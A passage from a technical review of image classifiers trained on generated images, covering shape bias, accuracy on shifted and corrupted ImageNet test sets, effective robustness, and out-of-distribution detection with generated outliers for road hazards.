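| Original | 73.0% | 51.6% | 64.5% |
| Through Stable Diffusion 1.5's autoencoder | 70.5% | 37.6% | 63.1% |
| Through SDXL's autoencoder | 69.7% | 37.1% | 62.8% |
| Through Flux's autoencoder | 70.6% | 37.7% | 63.4% |

The restored photographs kept their real objects, backgrounds and labels, so the loss of about 14 points on high frequencies must come from the autoencoder. This is good evidence that fine detail in generated images is faulty even when everything else is realistic.

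The effect on ordinary images is small, however. The autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 lowered the score by 2.5 points, while a ResNet-50 trained on that generator's images scored 27.5 points below one trained on photographs. The autoencoder would explain only about a tenth of that gap. It also can't explain why newer generators make worse training images, since Flux's autoencoder lowered the score no more than Stable Diffusion 1.5's.

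Together, the probes favor the explanation that generated textures are poor, but they don't account for the effect of captions on SynViT-B. Captions should make shapes more varied by changing pose and viewpoint, and in the probes they improved structure but left texture almost as poor. Both explanations therefore predict a higher shape bias with captions, yet it fell from 0.56 to 0.45 at 16 million images. Color may partly explain the drop. Burgert and colleagues point out that the textures in cue-conflict images also carry color and fragments of outline. If captions taught SynViT-B more realistic colors, the test would count this as greater reliance on texture. This idea is untested because the study of the thirteen generators didn't run the cue-conflict test, and Singh and colleagues didn't run the texture probes.

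### Classifiers built from a generator

A text-to-image generator can classify images without a second network. Jaini and colleagues added noise to each test image, then had the generator remove it once for each class, using a prompt that named the class, such as "A bad photo of a dog". The predicted class was the one whose reconstruction was closest to the original image. Used this way, Stable Diffusion had a shape bias of 0.93 and Google's Imagen 0.99, about the same as people.

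These figures describe the generators, not the models trained on their images. SynViT-B, trained on 16 million Stable Diffusion images, had a shape bias between 0.45 and 0.69, depending on the prompts. A network trained on generated images never performs the denoising that the generator was trained to do, and learns only from the finished images.

Jaini and colleagues suspected that the denoising was responsible for the generators' preference for shape. They trained a ResNet-50 on real ImageNet photographs and mixed each photograph $x$ with random noise $\epsilon$, much as a diffusion model does in training:

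$$x' = \sqrt{u}\,x + \sqrt{1-u}\,\epsilon$$

Here $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each image. When $u$ is near 1, the photograph is almost clean, and when it is near 0, the image is almost entirely noise. Most of the energy in a natural image is in its low frequencies, while the energy of random noise is spread evenly across all frequencies. Noise therefore hides fine detail first, and the network has to rely on broad shapes.

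Shape bias rose from 0.21 to 0.57 when the researchers added the noise only during training, and to 0.78 when they also added it to the test images. Because the task was harder, they trained for 300 epochs instead of the usual 90, so the noise wasn't the only change. The experiment still shows that a network trained on ordinary photographs can become strongly shape-biased without any new variety in their shapes. The high shape bias of models trained on synthetic images is therefore not in itself evidence that generated images vary widely in shape.

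Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that convolutional networks can learn to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture when the two conflict in the training images. Networks trained on real photographs with milder cropping and added color distortion, noise and blur classified by shape most of the time. Hermann and colleagues conclude that the networks' texture bias may come mainly from their training data.

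### Whether shape bias makes a model more robust

Many researchers value shape bias because they expect it to make models more robust. The idea goes back to Geirhos and colleagues, who trained a ResNet on stylized ImageNet pictures, in which texture is no longer a useful clue. It did better than an ordinary ResNet on most kinds of distorted image. Singh and colleagues give this link as a reason for measuring shape bias. Hermann and colleagues trained networks with noise and blur, and these also did better on unfamiliar test sets. But the noise and blur could have helped by preparing the networks for degraded images, rather than by increasing shape bias.

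Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024), in *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, tested the link on a larger scale. They trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes 39 times, each time altering the training images with a different augmentation, such as rotation, fog or darkening. They measured each network's shape bias and its accuracy on 17 sets of altered images. Five sets are grouped as "Style" and include sketches, silhouettes and edge drawings. The other twelve are grouped as "Noise" and contain digital degradations such as noise and blur.

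As shape bias rose, accuracy on the Style group usually rose too, but accuracy on the Noise group fell. The Style result was almost certain because a network must use shape to recognize sketches and silhouettes, which have lost most of their texture, and because the cue-conflict images are themselves one of the five sets. The fall on the Noise group is a counterexample, although it comes from one architecture and a fairly small training set.

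Jaini and colleagues' results on the same 17 sets of altered images also show that higher shape bias does not always come with higher accuracy. Adding noise in training more than doubled the ResNet-50's shape bias but raised its accuracy only from 0.56 to 0.57. Adding noise to the test images as well raised shape bias to its peak but lowered accuracy to 0.43. The CLIP model's accuracy was 0.71 with the 80 phrases that lowered its shape bias and 0.55 with the single phrase that raised it.

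Models trained on synthetic images show the same mismatch between shape bias and robustness. SynCLIP had the highest shape bias in the benchmark, yet it kept only 43% of its accuracy on corrupted photographs, compared with 67% for CLIP trained on real images. Singh and colleagues attribute such losses to generated images, which rarely contain the noise and blur found in real collections.

One result in the benchmark supports the usual belief. Among the twelve versions of SynViT-B, those with more shape bias tend to keep a larger share of their accuracy under corruption (the correlation is about 0.88, computed from the published values). The versions trained on CLIP phrases score highest on both measures. But the twelve versions differ only in their prompts and number of images, and more varied images could improve both measures without one causing the other.

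Reliance on shape could be a disadvantage in some edge cases. An overturned truck keeps its paint, tires and sheet metal, but its outline is unfamiliar. Jaini and colleagues found that all three generators they used as classifiers were considerably worse than people at recognizing rotated images, and that the generators also had trouble drawing a rotated or upside-down dog when prompted. A training set from such a generator would contain few overturned objects, and a classifier that had learned mainly upright outlines would have few other cues for recognizing them.

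## Accuracy on shifted and corrupted real images

Shape bias only roughly predicts how well a classifier will recognize an overturned truck, a drawing of a truck or a blurred photograph of one. Researchers also test this directly by measuring accuracy on real images that differ from ordinary ImageNet photographs in a known way. For models trained on generated images, nearly all the results measure only accuracy. Singh and colleagues measured calibration on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, but not on corrupted images.

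### What each test set changes

| Test set | Difference from ordinary ImageNet photographs | Size |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | Newly collected photographs, meant to resemble the originals | 10,000 images, 1,000 classes |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 50,000 images, 1,000 classes |
| ImageNet-R | Art, cartoons, paintings and sculptures | 30,000 images, 200 classes |
| ObjectNet | Objects at unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds | 113 classes shared with ImageNet |
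| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong | 7,500 images, 200 classes |
| ImageNet-C | ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur, weather effects or compression | 19 kinds of corruption |
| ImageNet-3DCC | ImageNet photographs with corruptions that depend on distance, such as fog | 12 kinds of corruption |

The image counts come from *Prompting without Panic* (2025), the ObjectNet details from Bansal and Grover, and the numbers of corruptions from Singh and colleagues.

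Comparisons on ImageNet-A need care because its makers kept only photographs that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had misclassified. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) describes the photographs as natural and unmodified. Sariyildiz and colleagues report that the standard ResNet-50 from the PyTorch library classifies 0.0% of them correctly, while another ResNet-50, trained on the same ImageNet photographs with a newer recipe, gets 11.1%. The two models differ by only four points on ordinary photographs.

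Testing only on images that one classifier got wrong can make equally good classifiers look very different. Suppose two classifiers each recognize half of 1,000 difficult photographs, and their mistakes are unrelated. If a researcher keeps only the 500 photographs that the first one got wrong, the first scores 0% and the second about 50%. A model trained on generated images makes different mistakes from a ResNet-50 trained on photographs, so keeping only the images that the ResNet-50 got wrong favors the model trained on generated images.

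### Training on generated images alone

Sariyildiz and colleagues tested their ResNet-50s on five sets of real images. The table gives accuracy in percent. All the generated images used a guidance scale of 2.0.

| Training images | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | R | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **100 classes** | | | | | |
| Real | 87.4 | 82.5 | 39.1 | 58.4 | 25.6 |
| Class name | 63.5 | 62.7 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 13.7 |
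| Class name and definition | 64.8 | 65.0 | 33.8 | 51.4 | 14.0 |
| Class name, parent term and scene | 63.1 | 62.0 | 38.7 | 64.0 | 21.9 |
| Class name and definition, 50 times as many images | 73.3 | 72.3 | 42.0 | 59.4 | 17.1 |
| **1,000 classes** | | | | | |
| Real (PyTorch) | 76.1 | 71.1 | 24.1 | 36.2 | 0.0 |
| Class name and definition | 42.9 | 43.0 | 16.6 | 26.3 | 3.6 |

With 100 classes, the model trained on images generated from plain class names was more accurate than the real-trained one on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, although it was 24 points behind on ordinary photographs. The ImageNet-R result covers few classes, because Sariyildiz and colleagues could score only those that are also in ImageNet-100. Bansal and Grover count 19 of them.

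Definitions lowered accuracy by 8 points on Sketch and 13 on R, probably because they replaced illustrations, such as those for "pirate ship", with more photographic images, leaving fewer drawings to train the classifier on.

The real-trained models lost about five points of accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, while the synthetic-trained models lost almost none. This smaller drop doesn't make the synthetic-trained models more robust. They were trained on no photographs from either collection, so ImageNet was about as different from their training data as V2 was. The real-trained models had an advantage on the ImageNet test because they were trained on photographs from the same collection.

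With 1,000 classes, the synthetic-trained model was less accurate than the PyTorch model on every set except ImageNet-A, where the PyTorch model scores zero by construction. On all five sets, it was less accurate than the ResNet-50 trained with the newer recipe. The larger number of classes may not fully explain these gaps, because the 1,000-class model at this guidance scale used prompts with definitions, which did worst on Sketch and R with 100 classes. At a guidance scale of 7.5, Sariyildiz and colleagues also tried prompts with scenes for 1,000 classes, and accuracy on R was 23.5%, against 15.9% with definitions.

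Training sets from newer generators have not clearly done better on ordinary photographs. In *Fast and Useful* (Bartkowiak, Michels and colleagues, 2026), the best ResNet-50 trained only on generated images for all 1,000 classes reached 44.1% accuracy, using images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 sampled without guidance. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* tested its classifiers on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so it does not show whether training on images from newer generators also makes classifiers worse at recognizing drawings or unusual views.

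Familiar objects in unfamiliar surroundings, such as an airplane in a forest, are another kind of shift. Singh and colleagues tested this with FOCUS, a set of about 21,000 images labeled by time of day, location and weather. They divided each model's accuracy on images with two uncommon attributes by its accuracy on images with none. SynResNet50 kept 44% of its accuracy and the real-trained ResNet50 kept 39%. The difference may be because the prompts for SynResNet50's training images put every class in 365 kinds of place. SynCLR also kept more than MoCo v3 (58% against 45%), but SynCLIP kept less than CLIP (54% against 63%).

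When Singh and colleagues pasted objects onto backgrounds from other classes, SynResNet50 kept 54% of its accuracy on the original images, while ResNet50 kept 85%. Cutting out and pasting an object leaves traces in the image, so this test may measure more than dependence on the background.

### Adding generated images to real ones

Bansal and Grover compared three training sets for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. One had 1.3 million real photographs, another had 1.3 million images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the third combined both. They trained five kinds of network on each set. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of one kind, ResNeXt-50.

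| Training images | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 78.4 | 68.5 | 25.0 | 42.2 | 40.6 |
| Generated | 32.4 | 26.2 | 21.6 | 37.4 | 19.4 |
| Both | 78.4 | 66.5 | 40.1 | 56.2 | 39.4 |

Across the five networks, adding the generated images to the real ones raised accuracy by about 15 points on Sketch and R, about 1 point on ObjectNet and not at all on V2. For the ResNeXt-50 alone, accuracy on V2 and ObjectNet fell slightly. The combined set was twice as large and training lasted the same number of epochs, so these networks also received twice as many updates. The extra updates could have improved accuracy everywhere, but they don't easily explain why the gains were mostly on drawings and other art.

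Much of the pattern comes from the prompts. Bansal and Grover put each class name into 80 phrases, dozens of which specify a rendition such as a sketch, painting, cartoon, tattoo or origami figure. Their generated images were closer by FID to Sketch and R than the real training photographs were, but farther from V2 and ObjectNet.

They also tested the effect of the phrases directly on 100 classes, by adding an equal number of generated images to the real ones.

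| Generated images added to the real ones | ImageNet | Sketch | R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7 | 28.6 | 49.8 | 42.3 |
| "A photo of a" and the class name | 87.4 | 35.7 | 59.5 | 44.9 |
| "A rendition of a" and the class name | 87.4 | 46.3 | 67.8 | 46.5 |
| All 80 phrases | 86.8 | 48.4 | 71.2 | 47.5 |

Training on generated photographs alone raised accuracy on Sketch by 7 points, while training on generated renditions alone raised it by 18. Most of the 18-point gain therefore came from training on the kind of image the test contains. This helps when the shift is known in advance, but it is weak evidence that the network would handle an unexpected one.

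The generator's training data also matters. In the same experiment on 100 classes, images from a diffusion model trained only on ImageNet left Sketch accuracy nearly unchanged (27.9% against 28.4%). Stable Diffusion had an advantage because its web training data included drawings. But most of the gain was possible without a generator. DeepAugment, which automatically distorts real photographs, reached 45.2% on Sketch, compared with 48.4% for Stable Diffusion's images.

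Bansal and Grover found that fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on ImageNet photographs made its images less useful for improving accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch. A ResNeXt-50 trained only on the fine-tuned model's images did better on ordinary photographs than one trained on the original model's images (38.1% versus 32.4%) but far worse on ImageNet-Sketch (9.4% versus 21.6%). Adding the fine-tuned model's images to the real ones raised accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by 3 points, compared with 15 for the original model's images, and gave no gain on ImageNet-R.

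Later studies also found that generated images help on shifted test sets. In 2025, *CNS-Bench* reported a gain of more than 10% on ImageNet-R from fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on generated images with shifts such as cartoon style and snow. Bartkowiak and colleagues used distilled generators, which are trained to imitate slower models in only a few denoising steps. They corrected the first step so that its result matched what the slower model would have produced without guidance. Adding images from the corrected generators to the full real training set raised accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R but slightly lowered it on ordinary photographs.

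Their eight standard prompts all described photographs, so prompting for sketches is probably not the only source of such gains. Bartkowiak and colleagues caution that better average accuracy doesn't show that a model performs well under rare visual conditions.

Results for mixing real and generated images are more favorable in self-supervised training. Some self-supervised methods train a network to give similar internal representations to two altered versions of one photograph. In *MixDiff*, Akbarian Bafghi, Harilal and colleagues (2024) replaced one of these versions with a generated variation of the photograph, which needs no text prompt, and then fitted a final classification layer on real images. Networks trained only on generated images usually did worse than those trained on real ones. Mixing the two did best on average, with a reported gain of about 27% (probably relative) across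 six shifted test sets, including ObjectNet and ImageNet-A.

ObjectNet is the most relevant of these sets for edge cases, because an object at an odd angle resembles an overturned truck more than a sketch does. In the large text-prompted experiment, accuracy improved less on ObjectNet than on any other set except V2. Jaini and colleagues found that generators have trouble drawing rotated objects, and none of the 80 phrases describes one.

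### Effective robustness

A more accurate classifier usually does better on shifted images too, so a high score on Sketch may show only that the classifier is good in general. Effective robustness is meant to remove this influence. It compares a classifier's accuracy on the shifted set with the accuracy expected from its ImageNet score:

$$\text{effective robustness} = A_{\text{shifted}} - \beta(A_{\text{ImageNet}})$$

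Here $A$ is accuracy and $\beta$ is a baseline fitted to ordinary classifiers trained on real images. If classifiers with 75% accuracy on ImageNet typically get 35% on ObjectNet, one that gets 75% on ImageNet but 40% on ObjectNet has an effective robustness of +5 points. Bansal and Grover fitted $\beta$ as a straight line.

By this measure, the models trained only on generated images were by far the most robust, averaging +35.6 points over four test sets, compared with +8.6 for the models trained on both real and generated images. On ObjectNet, the generated-only models scored +49.9. For the baseline accuracy to be zero or higher, their accuracy there would have to be at least 49.9%, but even the real-trained ResNeXt-50 reached only 40.6%. The baseline must therefore be negative, which is impossible for an accuracy.

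The next table shows the size of the problem on each set. The implied baselines are approximate because they use the accuracy of the ResNeXt-50 alone, while the published scores are averages over five networks. All values are in percentage points.

| | V2 | Sketch | R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published effective robustness, generated images only | +9.1 | +37.8 | +45.3 | +49.9 |
| Accuracy of the ResNeXt-50 | 26.2 | 21.6 | 37.4 | 19.4 |
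| Implied baseline | 17.1 | −16.2 | −7.9 | −30.5 |
| Effective robustness with a log-odds baseline | +4 | +17 | +29 | +11 |

The error comes from extrapolating the baseline. It describes classifiers trained on real images, which have high ImageNet accuracy, but Bansal and Grover extended it down to an ImageNet accuracy of about 30%. On ObjectNet, the line inferred from the reported numbers falls about 1.5 points for every point lost on ImageNet and reaches zero at an ImageNet accuracy of about 52%. Below that, every classifier counts as robust, and one that guessed at random would have an effective robustness of about +80.

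The same thing happens on corrupted images. At the highest severity of ImageNet-C, the generated-only models classified 3.3% of images correctly and the real-trained models 20.5%, yet the generated-only models scored +25.5 for effective robustness. That score implies a baseline accuracy of about −22%.

Fitting the line to log-odds, $\log\frac{A}{1-A}$, avoids impossible baselines, because log-odds always convert back to an accuracy between 0 and 1. The last row of the table uses a simple version, which assumes that ordinary classifiers lose the same amount of log-odds on a shifted set whatever their ImageNet accuracy, and takes that amount from the real-trained ResNeXt-50. The scores are still positive but much smaller.

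Even with a better baseline, effective robustness is hard to interpret for models trained only on generated images, because ImageNet is already a shifted test for them. A small drop from ImageNet to ObjectNet may mean only that both datasets are about equally far from the training images. Bansal and Grover suggest that the small drops may come from the variety of the generated images, but their experiment can't separate these explanations. The score is more trustworthy for models trained on both real and generated images. They match the real-trained models on ImageNet, so the baseline needs no extrapolation and the score is close to a plain difference in accuracy.

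### Noise, blur and compression

Singh and colleagues tested their thirteen models on ten corruptions. Five came from ImageNet-C: shot noise (the grain in photographs taken in poor light), motion blur, snow, pixelation and JPEG compression. The other five, from 3DCC, were two kinds of focus blur, two kinds of motion blur, and fog. The table shows how much of its accuracy on clean photographs each model kept under corruption, with a separate average for each set of corruptions, computed from the published accuracies.

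| Model | Accuracy on clean photographs | Kept on ImageNet-C | Kept on 3DCC | Kept on all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 80.1% | 60% | 72% | 66% |
| SynResNet50 | 42.9% | 15% | 52% | 34% |
| ViT-B | 76.8% | 65% | 74% | 70% |
| SynViT-B | 51.0% | 42% | 57% | 50% |
| MoCo v3 | 76.7% | 66% | 76% | 71% |
| SynCLR | 80.5% | 50% | 74% | 62% |
| CLIP | 68.3% | 59% | 74% | 67% |
| SynCLIP | 55.1% | 31% | 54% | 43% |

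Every model trained on synthetic images kept less of its accuracy than its real-trained counterpart, and the difference was larger on the ImageNet-C group. SynCLR, whose final layer was trained on real photographs, kept nearly as much of its accuracy as MoCo v3 on the 3DCC group but 16 points less on the ImageNet-C group. Training method also matters, since MAE, a self-supervised model trained on real images, kept only 51%, about as much as SynViT-B.

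Singh and colleagues didn't test their explanation, that generated images lack the noise and blur of real collections, but some of their other results fit it. On the ImageNet-C corruptions, the SynViT-B trained on 16 million images generated from the CLIP phrases kept 54% of its accuracy, while the versions trained on class names and captions kept 42% and 44%. The 80 CLIP phrases, which Bansal and Grover also used, include requests for blurry, pixelated, low-resolution and JPEG-corrupted photographs. Including real images in training had a larger effect. With 371 million training images, SynCLIP kept 31%, while versions trained on a mixture of real and synthetic images and on real images alone both kept 52%.

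Asking a generator for bad photographs isn't enough to make a model robust to corruption. Bansal and Grover's models trained only on generated images learned from the same 80 phrases, yet kept only about a tenth of their accuracy at the highest severity of ImageNet-C, compared with at least a quarter for the real-trained models. Faulty fine detail in generated images could be another cause. Noise, pixelation and compression all alter fine detail, and may more easily confuse a network that has learned unrealistic detail. Adding ordinary noise, blur and compression to the generated images before training would take little extra work and would help to separate the effect of faulty detail from that of too few degraded training images.

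SynResNet50 correctly classified 5.1% of the photographs with shot noise, so it would be calibrated on them only if its average confidence were also about 5%. Singh and colleagues published no confidence figures for corrupted photographs, so its actual average confidence is unknown.

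## Detecting inputs that belong to no training class

Unlike noisy or blurred photographs, inputs like the cow in the road don't show any class the model knows. The usual way to flag them is to look for low confidence.

### Thresholds, AUROC and false positives

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) introduced the simplest detector, maximum softmax probability, which is the confidence threshold described earlier. The paper warned that this probability is misleading on its own, because networks give high values to many wrong answers and unknown inputs. But the method only needs unknown images to generally score lower than known ones.

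Suppose a tester shows a network 20 photographs of its own classes and 10 photographs of other things.

| Confidence | Known images | Unknown images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.85 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.60 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 0 |

A threshold of 0.60 accepts 19 of the 20 known images, or 95%. It also accepts 5 of the 10 unknown images, so the false-positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR95, where lower is better) is 50%.

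AUROC, used earlier to compare sick and healthy patients, needs no threshold. There are 200 possible pairs of one known and one unknown image here, and the known image has the higher confidence in 163 of them, so the AUROC is 0.815. Guessing would give 0.5.

Some papers count the unknown images as the positives, including *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of about 40 detection methods. In these papers, FPR95 is the share of known images that a detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the unknown ones. AUROC is the same whether the known or the unknown images are the positives.

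### Why good calibration doesn't ensure detection

AUROC and FPR95 depend only on how confidence ranks the images, while ECE depends on the confidence values themselves. In the example of two bell curves, dividing the overconfident classifier's scores by a temperature of 4 reduces its ECE on real images from 0.117 to zero. But with two classes, confidence rises with distance from the boundary at any temperature, so the ranking doesn't change, and neither does the AUROC against any set of unknown images.

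The corrected classifier can still be very confident about unknown images. At $x = 4$, three standard deviations from the center of the nearer class, its confidence is above 0.999. Confidence is low for images that lie between the known classes, but an unknown object may lie far outside all of them.

With more than two classes, changing the temperature can change how images rank by confidence. Suppose a four-class network's top score for one image is 1 above the score of one other class and 10 above the remaining two, while its top score for a second image is 2.2 above all three others. The confidences are 0.73 and 0.75 at a temperature of 1, but 0.62 and 0.50 at a temperature of 2, so the second image becomes the more suspicious one. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) uses this effect by setting a very large temperature. The ranking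 then depends almost entirely on the top score's average lead over the others, which separated known from unknown images better.

Temperatures chosen to correct calibration usually have little effect on detection. For a ResNet-50 trained on real ImageNet photographs, Zhang and colleagues found that temperature scaling raised AUROC from 0.760 to 0.771 on unknown images that are hard to distinguish from the known classes, and from 0.852 to 0.876 on easier ones. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) found that temperature scaling generally improved calibration but had no strong effect on detection. On tabular patient data, *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations* (2024) reported that it improved detection by at most 1%.

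### Results for models trained on generated images

Singh and colleagues applied the maximum-softmax rule to the models in their benchmark. The known images were real ImageNet photographs. The unknown images came from SUN and Places, two collections of scenes, and from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. The table gives averages over these three collections.

| Model | AUROC | FPR95 |
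|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.86 | 60% |
| SynResNet50 | 0.70 | 86% |
| ViT-B | 0.84 | 59% |
| SynViT-B | 0.74 | 76% |
| MoCo v3 | 0.87 | 55% |
| SynCLR | 0.88 | 48% |
| CLIP | 0.76 | 79% |
| SynCLIP | 0.72 | 76% |

The two supervised models trained on generated images were clearly worse at detecting unknown images than their counterparts trained on real images, even though SynViT-B had about 13 times as many training images as ViT-B. SynResNet50 was close to useless as a detector. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet photographs, it also accepted 86% of the unknown images, compared with 95% for random guessing.

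SynCLR slightly outperformed MoCo v3, but its final layer, which produces the confidence, was trained on real ImageNet photographs. CLIP has a higher average AUROC than SynCLIP, but SynCLIP has a lower FPR95 and a higher AUROC on iNaturalist (0.74 against 0.68).

Part of the supervised models' deficit may come from their low accuracy on photographs. Zhang and colleagues note that detection often improves with accuracy on the known classes, and SynResNet50 misclassified most ImageNet photographs. Overconfidence alone would not explain the deficit, because a model can be too confident by a constant factor without ranking images any worse, as the bell curves show.

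The versions of SynViT-B trained on 16 million images show directly that calibration and detection can diverge:

| Prompts for the training images | ECE on ImageNet | FPR95 on SUN |
|---|---|---|
| Class name | 0.28 | 74% |
| Captions | 0.16 | 74% |
| CLIP phrases | 0.23 | 80% |

Captions cut the ECE by almost half but left the FPR95 unchanged. The CLIP phrases also lowered the ECE but made the model worse at detecting unknown scenes.

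### Setting the threshold on generated images

If a model is trained on generated images of trucks but not cows, real photographs of both differ from its training images. A detector that flagged every photograph would be correct that none came from the training distribution, but it would be useless for finding unknown classes. The detector must respond only to differences in class, not to differences between generated and real images.

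Detectors are poor at telling unknown classes from known objects that look different, even when the model was trained on photographs. Zhang and colleagues added corrupted photographs, artworks and newly collected photographs of ImageNet classes to the known test images. The AUROC of the maximum-softmax method fell from 0.760 to 0.608 on the harder unknown images and from 0.852 to 0.723 on the easier ones. They conclude that detectors are likely to flag known objects that merely look different. Training with AugMix, which distorts and mixes photographs, raised the AUROC on the harder images only from 0.608 to 0.631.

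Computing the benchmark's FPR95 requires setting the threshold on real photographs, which a developer with only generated images can't do. Suppose such a developer trains the four-class driving network and chooses a threshold of 0.90, which accepts 95% of the generated validation images. The acceptance rates below are invented to show what could happen on real roads.

| Threshold | Generated images of known classes | Real images of known classes | Real images of unknown classes |
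|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, set on generated images | 95% | 70% | 30% |
| 0.55, set on real images | 99% | 95% | 76% |

At the 0.90 threshold, the network rejects 30% of ordinary cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians and accepts 30% of the unknown objects. If one object in 1,000 is unknown, it raises about 430 false alarms for every unknown object it catches. Lowering the threshold to 0.55 removes most of the false alarms, but the network then accepts 76% of the unknown objects, the same share as for SynViT-B.

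If the network's confidence drops sharply on real images, a threshold of 0.90 would cause many false alarms by rejecting known objects. If its confidence barely drops, the same threshold would cause few false alarms but might accept most unknown objects. The developer can't see either problem in the generated validation images. Real photographs of the known classes would show which one is happening and allow a better threshold, but moving the threshold wouldn't improve how well confidence ranks known objects above unknown ones.

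### Generated outliers

Generators can also produce images that belong to none of a classifier's classes. A method called outlier exposure trains the classifier to give such images low confidence. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, real outliers helped mainly when they resembled the unknown images in the test. On CIFAR-100, training with them raised AUROC on the harder unknown images from 0.803 to 0.883, but several methods that used no outliers did better on the easier ones.

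Suitable outliers take work to collect, because someone must remove every image that shows a known class. Du, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dream the Impossible*, generated them instead. Their method, Dream-OOD, has four steps:

1. It trains an image network on real photographs so that each photograph's internal representation lies close to the generator's text representation of its class name.
2. It finds photographs on the edge of the known data, whose nearest neighbors are far away.
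3. It adds random noise to their representations and keeps the results that lie farthest from the known data.
4. It gives these points to Stable Diffusion in place of a class name, and the generator turns them into images.

A classifier then trains on the real photographs and 100,000 generated outliers, with an extra loss that teaches it to separate the two. With 100 ImageNet classes, Dream-OOD's FPR95 averaged 38.8% over four sets of real photographs from unknown classes, compared with 48.1% for maximum softmax probability. Accuracy on the known classes hardly changed. Much of the gain was available without outliers. ReAct, which only changes how a trained network computes its score, reached 41.2%. Dream-OOD did poorly on photographs of textures, where its FPR95 was 54.0%, compared with 12.9% for a method based on nearest neighbors.

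A detector whose known examples are all real and whose outliers are all generated could learn to recognize generated images rather than unknown classes. That shortcut could not have produced the gain here, because every unknown test image was real.

Detection depends heavily on the choice of outliers. When Du and colleagues generated outliers from the names of the other 900 ImageNet classes, AUROC was 0.878, lower than the 0.900 that maximum softmax probability reached without outliers. Adding too much noise in the third step produced images too far from the known classes to help the classifier draw a tight boundary. Mixing the text representations of two classes often produced images that still showed a known class.

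Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BOOD*, create outliers by taking the known images nearest to the classifier's boundaries between classes and shifting their representations until they cross. On CIFAR-100, they report an average FPR95 of 10.67%, compared with 40.31% for Dream-OOD. The procedure resembles the semantic mixing of Luo and colleagues, who instead divided the label between the two classes. Because an outlier method teaches the classifier that the image belongs to neither class, the detector may reject real ambiguous photographs that look like these outliers.

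These gains come from classifiers that learned their known classes from real photographs. For a model trained on synthetic images, both the known-class images and the outliers would be generated, but the detector would still have to handle real images.

### Unknown objects on real roads

Object detectors assign confidence only to objects they draw boxes around. They learn to treat everything outside their training classes as background, so a detector that was not trained on cows may draw no box around one, and a confidence threshold then cannot flag it.

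*Dream-Box* (2025) generates outliers as individual objects to train detectors. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, also give the detector an extra class for unknown objects. They used ChatGPT to list 90 kinds of objects that would be unusual in a street, then used Stable Diffusion to paint them into real street photographs, either on empty road or in place of an existing object. They checked the results with Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from text descriptions. This tightened the bounding boxes, removed those in which nothing had appeared, and caught cases where Stable Diffusion had redrawn the original object, including 1,307 where a car had become another car. Restoring the originals raised the trained detector's average precision on cars from 51.0 to 54.7.

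Average precision combines the share of the detector's boxes that are correct with the share of objects it finds, on a scale from 0 to 100. The table compares a detector trained only on known classes with the same kind of detector trained with painted outliers. For the first detector, every box counts as an unknown object. All three test sets contain real road hazards.

| Test set | Training | Average precision | Unknown objects found | False boxes |
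|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | Known classes | 11.3 | 142 of 557 | 144 |
| | With outliers | 47.6 | 474 of 557 | 471 |
| RoadAnomaly | Known classes | 2.4 | 445 of 731 | 6,772 |
| | With outliers | 25.2 | 419 of 731 | 1,222 |
| LostAndFound | Known classes | 5.4 | 553 of 1,928 | 3,932 |
| | With outliers | 29.8 | 1,245 of 1,928 | 2,565 |

The gains carry over to real objects, but unevenly. On RoadAnomaly, the detector trained with outliers found slightly fewer unknown objects but drew far fewer false boxes, which accounted for its advantage. Ilyas and colleagues point out that RoadAnomaly's images come from the web rather than a car's camera and often show dense groups, such as a flock of sheep, while their own training images contained at most three outliers.

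The baseline in the table is also weak. Grounding DINO, prompted with text and without training on outliers, reached 48.5 on RoadObstacle and 22.7 on RoadAnomaly. The best detectors trained with outliers reached 57.6 and 29.4.

Twenty of the 90 kinds of painted object also occur in the test sets, so the detectors might just have learned those. Removing those 20 from training lowered one detector's score by at most 1.5 points. It lowered the score of a version of Grounding DINO on LostAndFound by 3.6 points, but removing 20 kinds that are absent from the tests lowered it by 4.1, so the variety of objects seems to matter more than their overlap with the tests. Training with a quarter of the outliers gave most of the gain. With all of them, average precision fell by up to 2 points on the known classes overall and by 3.5 on bicycles. The study doesn't measure whether the detector's confidence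 in the "unknown" class is calibrated.

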